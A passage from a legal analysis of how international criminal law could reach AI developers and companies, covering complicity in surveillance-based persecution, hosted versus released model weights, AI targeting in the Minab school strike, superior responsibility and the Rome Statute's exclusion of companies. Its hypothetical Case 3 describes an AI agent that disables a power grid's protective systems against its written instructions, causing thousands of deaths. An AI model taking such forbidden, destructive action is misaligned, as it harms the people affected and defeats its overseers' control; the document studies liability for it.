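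The documents contain a lot about what the Libyan regime did and much less about what anyone in France knew. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amesys lawsuit (re Libya)* (2011) records the company's position that the equipment could not monitor telephone lines, that it signed the contract while France was repairing relations with Libya, and that it obeyed French and international law. The complaint was about internet traffic, so the point about telephones doesn't address it. The diplomatic argument is better because it supports a claim that the sellers expected the Libyans to use the system against terrorists.

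TRIAL International's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2026* (2026) lists a completed investigation into French "economic actors" for alleged complicity in torture in Libya, a description that fits Amesys. Completing an investigation does not mean that anyone has been sent to trial. A parallel case concerned the sale of surveillance equipment to Egypt in 2014 by Nexa Technologies, as Amesys had become. FIDH (2023) records that the indictments of Nexa and four of its executives and employees, for torture and enforced disappearances, were dismissed.

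Members of the Falun Gong spiritual movement brought a civil suit against Cisco and its executives in the United States in 2011. Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* describes their claim that Cisco had developed customised software in California for China's "Golden Shield", which the Chinese authorities used to identify, arrest and torture them. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court ruled for Cisco by 6 to 3 in June 2026. The majority held that courts cannot create new grounds for suing under the Alien Tort Statute and that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not cover aiding and abetting. No court decided whether Cisco had aided torture.

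### Who could be an accomplice in Case 2

The dates matter in Case 2 because helpers must have the required knowledge when they help. When the developer signed the contract in January, nobody there had reason to suspect persecution. The engineer's March email about a list of believers shows doubt about the official explanation, but not knowledge that the ministry would detain people. The first detentions came a month later.

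After the June report, which the head of policy judged credible, anyone who renews the contract or maintains the system is helping with detentions they have been told about. The chief executive would point to the ministry's denial. A prosecutor would reply that a government accused of secretly jailing people can be expected to deny it, and that the company's own expert had already assessed the evidence. Judges could infer knowledge from this but would not be required to.

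The prosecutor would also need to link the later help to later crimes. The list helps police find people and matters less once they are detained, so the strongest charge covers people detained after July. The ministry could have compiled a list by hand, but that is not a defence, because the software made the list faster to compile and more complete, which could well be a substantial effect.

| Rule | Help required | State of mind required | Chief executive after the July renewal |
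|---|---|---|---|
| Custom, following Taylor and Šainović | Substantial effect | Knowledge | Conviction plausible |
| Custom, following Perišić | Substantial effect, specifically directed at the crime | Knowledge | Arguable, because the engineers built the list for this customer |
| Article 25(3)(c) | Assistance, with the threshold unsettled | Purpose of facilitating the crime | Difficult, because the motive was revenue |
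| Article 25(3)(d) | Significant, intentional contribution to a group's crime | Knowledge of the group's intention | Conviction plausible |

The engineers are in a similar position if they read the June report and kept working on the system, although a court might give junior staff lighter sentences. The head of policy knew as much as the chief executive but only gave a warning, which helped nobody to commit a crime. Drosihn's acquittal also suggests that the head of policy was not an accomplice. If the head of policy had then drafted a press release dismissing testimony that the memo had called credible, that might have counted as assistance.

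### Hosted models and downloadable weights

The developer in Case 2 could stop helping, because it renews the contract and maintains the system. Many companies host their models on their own computers, and customers send requests over the internet. Others publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone can download and run the model without the company's involvement. Suppose the ministry had built its list with a downloaded model released a year before the detentions.

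A company that hosts a model helps a customer each time the model answers a request. Once the company learns that the customer is abusing the model, any further service is a new act of help that it knowingly provides, and it could stop helping by closing the account. It may also hold logs of the customer's requests, which a prosecutor could obtain.

The company that released weights did its only relevant act before the crime. It cannot recall the files, so learning of the detentions later does not turn the release into aiding and abetting. At the time of release, it probably knew that some of its many users would do something terrible, but that is different from knowing that a particular ministry was about to persecute a minority. The tribunals' rule about "one of a number of crimes" does not cover this case, because it assumes that the helper knows of perpetrators who are about to act. Without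 that limit, the publisher of a chemistry textbook could also be liable.

Releasing weights does not fully protect a developer. If a developer trained a model to recognise members of one minority and published it while a government was already rounding them up, it would have the relevant knowledge at the moment of release. A developer that later sent the ministry updates, or helped it tune the downloaded model, would be giving new help and would be judged on what it knew by then. A copy installed on the ministry's own servers under a support contract is an intermediate case, because the company may be unable to switch it off but can stop repairing it.

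This gives companies an awkward incentive to give up control of their models, because a company that keeps control, and could therefore prevent abuse, is more exposed to prosecution. A host could also reduce its exposure by keeping no logs, much as the commanders Kwik discusses could avoid asking about past strikes. Prosecutors can limit this second problem by sending notice letters of the kind the ICC's policy describes, but they can do little about the incentive to give up control while the test depends on what a company knew when it provided help.

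### Recommendation algorithms

A developer can also contribute to a crime by influencing the people who commit it. Article 25(3)(b) covers someone who orders, solicits or induces a crime. Coco thinks it could reach an engineer who builds an algorithm to promote incitement, even if the engineer has no connection to the attackers. The promoted posts must have actually influenced the attackers, because nobody can induce a person who has already decided to commit the crime.

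Most platforms are harder to fit into this rule. An algorithm that promotes whatever keeps people reading may spread calls for violence because angry people read a lot, though nobody at the company chose that result. Coco notes that some tribunals have accepted awareness of a "substantial likelihood" that a crime would follow. Under that standard, internal research showing that the algorithm was contributing to a massacre could be strong evidence against executives who left it running. It would still be difficult to prove that a recommended post moved a particular attacker to act, and that the attacker would not have acted without it.

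### The strike on the school in Minab

The attack on the school in Minab raises the question of developers as accomplices in a real war. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's account of a Bloomberg investigation, says that two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds on the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. At least 123 of the dead were children. President Trump publicly blamed Iran before the American investigation had finished.

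Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. Some headlines have reported this as a finding that AI caused it. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* is one example, but its summary lists over-reliance on Palantir's Maven system as one factor among several. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that the military delayed a related intelligence review. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) says the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November.

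Maven analyses data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. It supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to the opinion article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), which cites Reuters. Palantir has disclaimed responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). In November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) described the company as putting new emphasis on protecting civilians.

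Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time, and A Contrario ICL also notes reports that Claude supported operations linked to Iran. According to *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, June 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. Anthropic had earlier refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. That refusal would be evidence that the company did not intend to facilitate crimes, but also that it had thought about how military use could go wrong.

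Nothing published shows that anyone at either company committed a crime. A prosecutor who charged one of their employees as an accomplice would first have to prove that somebody in the American chain of command had committed a crime. The UN mission saw grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but a conviction needs proof beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person had the required state of mind. If everyone who approved the target believed it was a military site, there may be no principal offender under the ICC's rules. The Yugoslavia tribunal's recklessness standard would leave more room to find one. Neither the United States nor Iran is a member of the ICC, so the Court may lack jurisdiction.

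The prosecutor would then have to show that the software had a substantial effect on this strike. For Maven, that means finding out whether its recommendation put the school on the target list or only repeated an entry that analysts would have used anyway. For Claude, it means establishing what the model did with the Minab data, if it handled any. The Pentagon probably holds the records needed to answer these questions.

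Knowledge would be the hardest element to prove. Palantir's staff knew that the military bought and used Maven to choose targets, but helping an army find lawful targets is not a crime. The prosecutor would need evidence that a particular person knew officers were going to attack civilians with the system's help. An engineer who knew that Maven did not flag old data and that officers assumed it did would have been aware of a serious danger, which might be recklessness but is not knowledge of a crime. Article 25(3)(d) would not help much either, because it requires a group with a criminal purpose, and an air campaign that hits a school by mistake does not have one.

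The same suppliers would be in a somewhat weaker position after a second such strike. They now know from press reports how outdated records and trust in the software can together lead to one, and a prosecutor could ask what they changed. But their answer would still be about how they handled a risk of error, unless the officers involved had stopped caring whether their targets were civilian and the suppliers knew it.

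## Harm by an AI system that no person intended

Aiding, instigating and failing to control subordinates are all forms of liability for somebody else's crime. Someone who lends a gun for a murder is an accomplice to it, but if the gun falls off a shelf and kills someone, the lender is not an accomplice because nobody has committed murder. Most lawyers think an AI system cannot commit a crime because it lacks the required mental element. On that view, when the agent in Case 3 disables the grid's protective systems and 6,000 people die, there is no crime that anyone at either company could have assisted or failed to prevent.

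Lawyers have proposed several ways around this, and Case 3 is a good test of them. A peacetime blackout probably fits none of the core crimes, but even if a court accepted that these deaths could amount to murder as a crime against humanity, it would still need a person to convict.

### Acting through another person

Article 25(3)(a) lets the ICC convict someone who commits a crime "through another person", even if that other person is not guilty of anything. The usual example is a man who gives a child a parcel with a bomb inside to carry to a neighbour. If the bomb kills someone, the man is guilty of murder even though the child delivered it. ICC judges have also used the provision against leaders who control an organisation so tightly that its members carry out their orders almost automatically.

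Several scholars would treat an AI system like a child whom an adult uses to commit a crime. The rule on committing a crime through another person seems to fit well, because it applies even when the go-between is innocent, as a machine always is. Coco objects that the rule requires another *person*, and that someone who sends an autonomous drone to kill a rival commits the murder directly, using the drone as a sniper uses a rifle. Coco adds that the distinction has little practical effect, since the human counts as a perpetrator either way.

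The human must also have the same state of mind either way. The man with the parcel is guilty because he knew what was in it. Article 30 would require that the chief executive in Case 3 meant people to die or was virtually certain that they would, and the safety team's memo does not prove either. It is also hard to say that anyone acted "through" the agent when it changed the grid settings, because its written instructions forbade the change.

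### Foreseeable crimes outside a common plan

The ICC can convict several people as joint perpetrators if they share a plan and each makes an essential contribution to it. Coco imagines a data analyst who hides a targeting system's false positives, an engineer who overrides its safeguards and a general who authorises the strike. All three have committed the crime, though none of them did everything. Joint perpetration works well for the problem of many hands when the people involved know what they are doing, but it is no use when they don't, because the plan must be virtually certain to lead to a crime.

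The Yugoslavia tribunal developed a less demanding doctrine called joint criminal enterprise. Duško Tadić had taken part in driving non-Serbs out of the Prijedor region of Bosnia. An armed group he belonged to killed five men in the village of Jaskići, but prosecutors could not show that he had killed any of them himself. In 1999 the appeal judges held him responsible because killings were a natural and foreseeable consequence of expelling people by force, and he had willingly taken that risk. This "extended" form of the doctrine comes closer than anything else in the case law to convicting people for harm outside their plans.

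Winter (2021), in *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons*, proposes using the doctrine of joint criminal enterprise against programmers. As soldiers hand decisions to autonomous weapons, the people who write the code gain the influence that soldiers lose, and Winter thinks criminal responsibility should move with it. Winter expects the ordinary modes of liability not to reach programmers, who have little motive to make a weapon commit war crimes and whose colleagues would probably notice if they tried. Winter also relies on the Tadić judgment to argue that an accomplice's help must be specifically directed at a particular crime. The Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges had rejected that requirement in 2014, so aiding and abetting is a more promising charge against developers than Winter allows, provided that somebody else has committed a crime.

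The extended doctrine also requires that at least two people share a plan that itself involves a crime, and that the accused contribute significantly to it. In Case 3 the developer and the electricity company planned to move some software to new machines. That plan was lawful, so the doctrine does not cover the deaths that followed, however foreseeable they were. In Case 2 the ministry did have a criminal plan, but the developer's staff wanted only the revenue. Coco notes that developers may finish their work years before anyone uses the system, which makes a shared plan even harder to prove.

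Somebody must also commit the additional crime. Suppose that engineers and camp officials agree to detain a minority unlawfully, and a guard beats a prisoner to death. The engineers could be liable for the killing if it was a foreseeable result of the detentions and they took that risk. But if prisoners die in a fire because a software fault locked the doors, nobody has committed a murder that the doctrine could attribute to the engineers. They would still be liable for the detentions, and perhaps for some of the deaths on another basis.

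The ICC does not apply the doctrine. Article 25 does not mention it, and the judges who sent Lubanga to trial in 2007 chose a test based on who had control over the crime. Article 25(3)(d), the Statute's rule on group crimes, requires at least knowledge of what the group intends. The virtual certainty required under Article 30 is a much higher standard than foreseeability.

Other courts disagree about the doctrine. According to Scharf and Bazzy's *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (2026), the tribunals for Rwanda and Sierra Leone followed the Tadić ruling, but the court that tried Khmer Rouge leaders in Cambodia held that the extended form was not part of international law in 1975. Critics call the extended form "guilt by association". A national court that accepted it as customary international law could use it, though Coco doubts that many states have written it into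 their laws.

### Superior responsibility

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes superiors liable for crimes they failed to prevent or punish. It treats military commanders more strictly than civilian superiors. Public.Law's *Responsibility of commanders & other superiors* includes the part on civilian superiors.

| | Military commander | Civilian superior |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have committed the crimes | Forces under the commander's effective control | Subordinates under the superior's effective control |
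| State of mind | Knew, or "should have known" | Knew, or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes |
| Activities covered | No separate limit | Those within the superior's "effective responsibility and control" |
| Duty | Take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or report them to the authorities | The same |

A general can be guilty of crimes committed by troops for failing to read field reports that a competent general would have read. A factory director who doesn't read staff reports is less likely to be guilty of crimes committed by staff, unless the director already had clear information about them and chose to ignore it. Neither has to succeed in stopping the crimes. The ICC's trial judges convicted Bemba as a commander in 2016, but its appeal judges acquitted him in 2018, partly because the trial judges had not properly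 considered how little he could do from another country.

"Should have known" is one of the lowest standards of fault in the Statute, which is why it appeals to people who want to close the responsibility gap. But it applies only to the commander. The subordinates must still have committed a crime, with the state of mind that crime requires.

### Software as a subordinate

Scharf and Bazzy want judges to solve this problem by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". They begin with the war in Gaza, where the Israeli military used systems called Lavender and Gospel to recommend targets. Human approval of such recommendations can be a formality. According to press reports Scharf and Bazzy cite, Lavender identified targets correctly about 90% of the time, and analysts often spent only twenty seconds on each recommendation, mainly checking that the person was male.

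Under Scharf and Bazzy's proposal, commanders would have duties towards the software similar to those they have towards soldiers. "Training" would mean testing the software and correcting its biases, and commanders would have to monitor it and step in when it went wrong. Discipline would apply to the people behind the software. Developers, procurement officers and operators would also count as commanders of the parts they control. Because the standard would be "should have known", nobody would gain by staying ignorant, which would address the problem Kwik describes. Scharf and Bazzy think judges could do this without a new treaty, and worry that reopening the existing treaties might weaken them.

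Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, had already argued against this kind of proposal. Command responsibility requires effective control, which judges recognise by signs such as the power to issue orders, promote or discipline people, and open investigations. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, writing about autonomous cyber weapons, argue that commanders have comparable powers over a machine because they can withdraw it, replace it or restrict where it operates. Spadaro replies that armies take such decisions about every weapon they own. The law also defines effective control partly by the ability to punish subordinates or hand them over to prosecutors. A commander can do neither to a machine, and so does not have effective control over it.

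Buchan and Tsagourias's second argument deals directly with the missing crime. Suppose a soldier shoots a prisoner because a comrade is holding a gun to the soldier's head. The soldier may have a defence, but many lawyers think a commander who could have stopped the killing is still liable. Buchan and Tsagourias conclude that the prohibited act alone is enough to make a commander liable, and that a machine can carry out that act. Spadaro answers that such excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never have the mental element. The soldier intended to kill the prisoner, so every element of the crime is present even if the soldier is not to blame. A weapon that mislabels a school is much more like a soldier who honestly believes the school is a barracks, and that soldier has not committed the crime.

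Scharf and Bazzy's version has a further problem. They accept that decision-support systems are not sentient and do not decide autonomously, and they want prosecutors to find blameworthy humans. If an analyst approves a strike on someone the analyst knows is a civilian, the analyst is already a guilty subordinate under the ordinary rules. But if the analyst honestly believes the person is a fighter, the software would have to be the guilty subordinate, and by their own account it cannot be.

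Their other proposal, the "digital co-perpetrator", would make people accessories to what the AI system does. They rely on Katanga's conviction for helping the militia that attacked Bogoro, and compare the software to Katanga, who made the killings possible without carrying them out. But Katanga was an accessory because the attackers intended their crimes. If the software corresponds to Katanga, the officers who order the strikes correspond to the militia, and the prosecutor must prove what the officers knew. Article 25(3)(d) also refers to a "group of persons", as Coco points out, and it does not cover a contributor who merely should have known.

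Both proposals also face an obstacle in Article 22, under which judges may not extend the definition of a crime by analogy. Case Matrix Network's *Article 22*, a commentary on the provision, traces it to a 1996 agreement that the Statute should define its crimes clearly and precisely. Scharf and Bazzy describe AI systems as "analogous to subordinates", which sounds like the kind of reasoning Article 22 forbids. They could answer that Article 22 concerns the definition of a crime, whereas Articles 25 and 28 set out ways of being responsible for one. That is a fair reading of the text, but convicting a commander for an act that no subordinate committed would punish conduct that was not previously criminal, which the principle of legality exists to prevent.

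None of this would help much in Case 3. Even if the agent were the chief executive's subordinate, the "should have known" standard would not apply, because the chief executive is a civilian superior. The safety team's memo warned of a possible accident, but it did not clearly indicate that the agent was about to kill anyone.

### Executives and their human staff

Superior responsibility applies as usual when the subordinates are people who use or build AI systems. Spadaro uses past judgments to suggest that a commander should ensure operators are trained in how the system works, how it can fail and how to switch it off. The commander should also obtain reports on its strikes, restrict where and when it operates, and if necessary take it out of service until it is fixed. After a first malfunction, both the commander and the operator are on notice.

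Command responsibility requires a guilty subordinate even when the commander had notice. Suppose a general in Case 1 knew that the system had twice marked civilian buildings as military, and that the air commander had dropped the approval step. A competent general would have intervened. But if the ICC acquits the air commander because of an honest mistake, it must acquit the general too, at least on this charge. A court that accepts recklessness for the war crime of attacking civilians might convict the air commander, and could then consider the general's liability.

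Company managers can count as superiors under international criminal law. In 2000 the Rwanda tribunal convicted Alfred Musema, the director of a tea factory, of genocide. The judges held that he was the superior of factory employees who had joined attacks on Tutsi, partly because he had the power to dismiss them. Musema had also taken part in the attacks, so his case is weak evidence that a court would convict an executive for inaction alone.

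In Case 3 the developer's chief executive clearly has authority over the safety team, the engineers who released the agent and whoever wrote the vague customer document. None of them meant to kill anyone or was virtually certain that people would die, so the chief executive had no crimes to prevent. The chief executive has no authority over the electricity company's engineer or the shift that missed the alert. Their own managers do, but those employees were careless, which is not enough for murder.

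Now suppose the grid failed because a government had used the agent to cut off heating to a rebellious region. One of the developer's engineers knows this and keeps adapting the agent for the government. The head of engineering receives an email explaining this and does nothing. The engineer could be an accomplice, and Spadaro notes that complicity of this kind can count as a subordinate's crime. The head of engineering would therefore have to stop the engineer's work and report the matter to the authorities. It would also be sensible to cut off the customer and preserve the records, if the head of engineering had the power to do so. The head of engineering could be convicted for failing to take reasonable steps, even without having worked on the agent.

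The same reasoning adds a possible defendant in Case 2. The head of policy there only gave a warning, so was probably not an accomplice, and does not supervise the engineers. A head of engineering who read the June report and let the team keep maintaining the system would be much more exposed to liability. This charge is somewhat uncertain because judges and scholars disagree about whether the superior's failure must have contributed to the subordinates' crime.

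Coco raises a more ambitious possibility, which starts from some commentators' view that superior responsibility should be an offence of neglecting a duty, separate from the crimes of subordinates. If courts adopted that view, the offence might develop into a general duty to take feasible steps against certain harms, including harms done by AI. This would fit Case 3 far better than "digital subordinates" would, because the chief executive's failure would itself be the crime. But it would be a considerable change in the law, as Coco acknowledges. A court would also still have to decide whether one memo was a clear enough warning to a civilian.

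### Punishing the AI system

If no person is guilty, a court could seek to convict the AI system itself. Swart argues for this "electronic liability" because the people behind an AI system are often hard to identify and may be hiding. It would apply in addition to any charges against people. Swart thinks the word "person" in the Rome Statute could be read to include artificial persons, but recommends amending Articles 1 and 25(1) to make this explicit.

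Legal personality is less of an obstacle than it may seem. Companies have it, New Zealand has granted it to some rivers, and a judge in Argentina recognised an orangutan as a legal person, though an American court refused to do the same for an elephant called Happy in 2022. Swart argues that the law can give this status to anything. Legal personality would not give an AI system a guilty mind, so Swart would convict it under strict liability and impose fines and guarantees that the conduct will not recur. Such convictions could not serve retribution, but Swart thinks they could deter crimes, record what happened and help victims.

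It is unclear who would pay the fine. The agent in Case 3 has no money, so in practice the developer would pay, and Swart wants the "unseen" manufacturer to bear the consequences. If so, it would be simpler to charge the developer. Swart also worries that a torturer could escape liability by using an automated interrogator from far away, because the Statute requires the victim to be in the accused's custody or control. But a prisoner in a cell that the accused runs is under the accused's control wherever the accused is.

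Punishment is also meant for someone who could have chosen to do right. Sparrow's point that a machine cannot suffer applies here too. Spadaro thinks that reprogramming or deactivating a weapon would serve almost none of the usual aims of punishment. Deactivating the agent in Case 3 would stop it from damaging another grid, but a regulator could order that without a trial, as it would recall a car with faulty brakes.

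A future AI system might have something that counts as a mental element, and Coco rules one out only for AI "as usually conceptualized". Even so, the agent in Case 3 would have a good defence. It seems to have acted on the grid deliberately, but its aim was to finish a software migration. To convict it of murder under Article 30, a prosecutor would need evidence, perhaps from its logs, that it had predicted the deaths with near certainty and carried on.

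Abbott and Sarch, who introduced the term "hard AI crime", decided against punishing AI in their 2019 article. They did argue that comparisons with corporate crime and strict liability make the idea coherent, and that convictions might deter developers and express condemnation. But they thought punishing AI would have serious drawbacks and would require radical changes to the law. They preferred modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, together with wider civil liability.

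Crootof (2016), in *War torts*, accepts that no one can or should be criminally liable if an autonomous weapon commits a serious violation and no human acted intentionally or recklessly. Most of these proposals try to avoid that conclusion. The principle would protect the operator in Case 1, but not necessarily the chief executive in Case 3, who read the safety team's warning and released the agent anyway.

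## Why companies were left out of the Rome Statute

A prosecutor who cannot prove a case against any individual at an AI developer might prefer to charge the company itself. Article 25(1) prevents this at the ICC. States argued for almost two years over whether the Court should be able to try companies, and dropped the idea only in the last days of the Rome conference. The proposal's final draft would have covered many of today's AI companies, but the Court could have convicted a company only after convicting one of its leaders.

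### Organisations and firms at Nuremberg

Delegates on both sides of the 1998 debate appealed to the Nuremberg trials. Under Article 9 of the Nuremberg tribunal's charter, judges trying a member of an organisation could declare the organisation criminal. Under Article 10, national courts could then try other members simply for belonging to it, and nobody could contest that declaration. De Tommaso (2021), in *Corporate Criminal Liability and International Criminal Law*, explains that the aim was to speed up thousands of later trials. The tribunal had no power to fine an organisation, and the Allies had already disbanded those on trial.

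Prosecutors named six organisations, all of them parts of the Nazi state, party or armed forces. The judges declared three criminal: the SS, the Gestapo together with the SD security service, and the Nazi Party's Leadership Corps. They did not declare the Reich Cabinet criminal because it had so few surviving members that courts could easily try them individually. The declaration against the Leadership Corps covered only members who had known of its crimes or taken part in them, according to an extract on PHDN, a French website about Holocaust history.

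In August 1946 Abraham Pomerantz, an American lawyer preparing the later Nuremberg trials, suggested indicting IG Farben and the steel and arms maker Krupp as companies. He argued that the word "person" in the Allies' legal texts could include a corporation, and that a case against the firms would make it easier to convict their directors. The idea went no further, and no record of the reasons survives. De Tommaso found no evidence that anyone had rejected it as legally impossible.

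American prosecutors tried 42 individuals from IG Farben, Krupp and the Flick steel and coal group, rather than the companies themselves. In the IG Farben judgment of 1948, the Nuernberg Military Tribunal noted that the company was "not before the bar". Since "corporations act through individuals", prosecutors had to prove that a particular director had taken part in a crime or knowingly approved it. The judges thought the firm had followed close behind the German army in plundering occupied countries, but sometimes they could not tell who had set the policy or whether the directors had been told the facts that made it criminal. The tribunal convicted 13 defendants and acquitted ten, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's article *Subsequent Nuremberg Proceedings, Case 6, the IG Farben Case*. The longest sentence was eight years.

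IG Farben itself did not escape. The Allies had seized its property in November 1945 under an occupation law, without a trial.

### The drafts of 1996 to 1998

In August 1996 France gave the UN committee preparing the ICC's statute a complete draft that covered "juridical persons", another term for legal persons. The rule closely followed one in France's new penal code, and the penalties went as far as dissolving the company. The United Nations' *Chairman's Text* (1997) included a version of the rule in square brackets, which marked it as disputed. That version would have given the Court jurisdiction over juridical persons other than states for crimes committed "on behalf of such juridical persons or by their agencies or representatives". A footnote recorded a "deep divergence of views", with many delegations strongly opposed to the idea and some strongly in favour. Some thought civil or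 administrative liability might be a middle ground, but the committee had not discussed this thoroughly.

The draft that went to Rome, printed in the United Nations' *Report of the Preparatory Committee* (1998), still had the brackets and the footnote. These early paragraphs did not require a court to convict anyone else before convicting the company, and De Tommaso thinks their wording might have covered crimes by any employee acting for it. In Case 2, the engineers' conduct could then have been enough to make the developer liable.

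France had meanwhile written a new version about "criminal organisations", hoping to win over countries that did not prosecute companies. Its delegate presented this on 16 June 1998 and argued that the Statute should go at least as far as the Nuremberg charter, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 1st Meeting* (1998). Under this version, if a person had committed a crime on an organisation's behalf or with its assent, the Court could declare the organisation criminal, fine it and confiscate the proceeds. China's delegate objected that Nuremberg was a poor precedent, correctly pointing out that the declarations there had been a step towards trying individuals and that the organisations had received no punishment.

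Singapore and Tanzania preferred the older paragraphs. Tanzania's delegate gave the example of Rwanda, where companies had allegedly stored arms bought with their profits and distributed them from their warehouses, with the full knowledge of their representatives. Tanzania wanted courts to be able to fine or liquidate such companies as well as try the people who ran them.

The delegates referred the question to a working group. France led three weeks of informal talks, with help from the Solomon Islands, and dropped the "criminal organisations" approach.

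### The working paper of 3 July 1998

Under the United Nations' *Working Paper on Article 23, Paragraphs 5 and 6* (1998), the ICC could have given judgment against a company for a crime in the Statute only if:

- the Court had convicted a natural person of that crime;
- that person had been in a position of control within the company, under the law of the state where the company was registered at the time;
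- the person had committed the crime while acting on the company's behalf, with its "explicit consent" and in the course of its activities; and
- the prosecutor's charges had alleged both the control and the consent.

The prosecutor could have charged the company and the person together or separately, and the Court could have tried them jointly. Even in a joint trial, judges would have needed to convict the person before turning to the company. De Tommaso explains that the penalties were fines and forfeiture.

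The control requirement narrowed the earlier drafts considerably. De Tommaso compares it to English law, under which a company was traditionally liable only for crimes committed by people senior enough to count as its directing mind. A crime by a sales manager or an engineer would not normally have made the company liable.

The consent requirement is the hardest to interpret. A company can consent only through people, and boards hardly ever vote to commit a crime, so almost no case would qualify if the company had to consent to the crime itself. But the working paper uses the phrase to describe how the person was "acting", so a judge could have taken it to mean consent to the conduct, such as signing a contract. The legal scholar Andrew Clapham, whom De Tommaso quotes, thinks these words would have protected a company whose executive acted purely for personal gain.

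The working paper defined a juridical person as a corporation whose "concrete, real or dominant objective is seeking private profit or benefit". It excluded states, public bodies exercising state authority, international public bodies, and organisations registered and acting as non-profits under national law.

### Why the proposal failed

The official record of 16 June shows which objections states were willing to make in public. Several of the thirty delegations that spoke pointed out that their own law, or that of many other countries, did not recognise crimes by companies, which complicated complementarity. If two companies took part in the same massacre and only one came from a state that could prosecute companies, that state could keep its company out of the ICC by trying it at home. The other state could not, even if it were willing, so its company would be much more exposed to prosecution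 at the ICC. Ukraine's delegate asked whether the ICC would treat the procedures of a country that could not prosecute companies as ineffective or non-existent.

Other objections were practical. Sweden's delegate asked who would represent a company whose representative was accused of the same crime, and what would happen if the company closed down to escape justice. Poland's delegate expected insurmountable problems with evidence. Australia could prosecute companies at home but doubted that states could enforce the Court's findings against organisations. Slovenia had recently needed about forty provisions to add corporate crime to its own law, and its delegate suggested leaving the matter to future legislators. The American delegate thought consensus would be difficult and that the Court could work well without jurisdiction over companies.

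Events after the working paper are less well documented. The group discussed it on 7 July, and France withdrew it with less than two weeks of the conference left. De Tommaso relies on accounts by Clapham and other scholars for the withdrawal. According to Biggs in *International Criminal Law and Corporate Actors*, Per Saland, who chaired the group, later wrote that time had run out for its most difficult issues.

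David Scheffer, who led the American delegation, writes in *Corporate Liability under the Rome Statute* (2016) that companies were left out because there was too little time, too few countries had corporate criminal law for complementarity to work, and many governments might have refused to ratify the treaty. The record of 16 June supports all three reasons. Iran's delegate, for instance, warned that including companies might discourage states from joining. But Scheffer is not neutral, as he later filed a brief in the US Supreme Court supporting people who were trying to sue an oil company over human rights abuses.

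A country's own law did not always determine its position. El Salvador's delegate opposed the proposal even though the country's law recognised corporate crime. Clapham recalls that Italy spoke in favour, although its law did not recognise corporate crime.

### Rejection or unfinished business

Lawyers have since disagreed about what the omission means, mostly in American lawsuits against companies. In 2012 the British and Dutch governments told the Supreme Court that the drafters had "deliberately excluded" corporations from the ICC's jurisdiction. In *Jesner v. Arab Bank* (2018), a case about whether foreign companies could be sued under the Alien Tort Statute, Justice Anthony Kennedy cited the negotiations as evidence that international criminal law had rejected corporate liability. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, thought the negotiations showed only that national practice varied.

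De Tommaso agrees with Sotomayor that the proposal failed for practical rather than theoretical reasons. This is mostly right, but some delegates also objected on principle. Mexico's delegate said that states had always assumed the Court would try only human beings, and Sweden's said that individual responsibility was the idea behind the whole project. Both objections concerned the purpose of this particular court. Greece's delegate went further, saying that all criminal responsibility could be traced back to individuals. The IG Farben judges had found this much harder to do than the Greek delegate implied.

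States did not agree during the negotiations to let the ICC try companies. That doesn't prove they thought companies could not commit international crimes, and some later treaties and tribunals have accepted, in various forms, that they can. Nor is the withdrawn proposal evidence that companies were already liable for such crimes in 1998. Clapham describes the exclusion as something like a rule of procedure, which seems to be the best reading because Article 25(1) limits only whom the Court may try.

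The ICC's judges cannot interpret the Rome Statute to cover companies, because Article 25(1) refers to "natural persons" and the drafters removed the paragraphs that would have added companies. Only an amendment could now include them. In 1946, Pomerantz could argue that "person" included a corporation because nothing in the Allies' texts ruled it out. Swart makes a similar argument about machines under the Rome Statute, but the words "natural persons" exclude them too.

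### The 1998 text applied to Cases 2 and 3

In Case 2 the working paper might have made a real difference. The developer is a company that seeks revenue, and its chief executive is plainly in a position of control. The chief executive renewed the contract in July on the company's behalf and in the ordinary course of its business, after the head of policy had judged the reports of detentions credible. Under the paper's proposal, if the ICC convicted the chief executive under Article 25(3)(d) of knowingly contributing to the ministry's crime, it could then consider the company's liability, fine it and take its proceeds from the contract, which would stay with the shareholders if the only penalty were a prison sentence for the executive.

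The company's lawyers would argue that the company had not consented. If the board had approved the renewal after reading the memo, the prosecutor would have a strong case. If the chief executive had signed alone, judges would have to decide whether someone with authority to sign can also consent for the company. Accepting this would make the consent requirement nearly empty, because the person whose crime is at issue would also be the one consenting to it, but rejecting it would reward boards that asked few questions about large contracts.

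If instead the head of policy had never sent the memo and the chief executive had renewed the contract in ignorance, a court might still convict the engineers, who had read the June report and kept maintaining the system. But the engineers did not control the company, so the developer would escape liability. A developer could also escape liability if its chief executive died before the verdict or fled, since the ICC does not try people in their absence. Similarly, the Nuremberg judges postponed the case against Gustav Krupp, the head of the Krupp firm, because of his ill health and never tried him.

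Corporate groups would also have been difficult to prosecute. If a foreign subsidiary had signed the contract with the ministry, the prosecutor would have had to convict a person who had control of the subsidiary under the law of the place where it was registered. To convict the parent company, the prosecutor would have had to meet all the same conditions for it separately.

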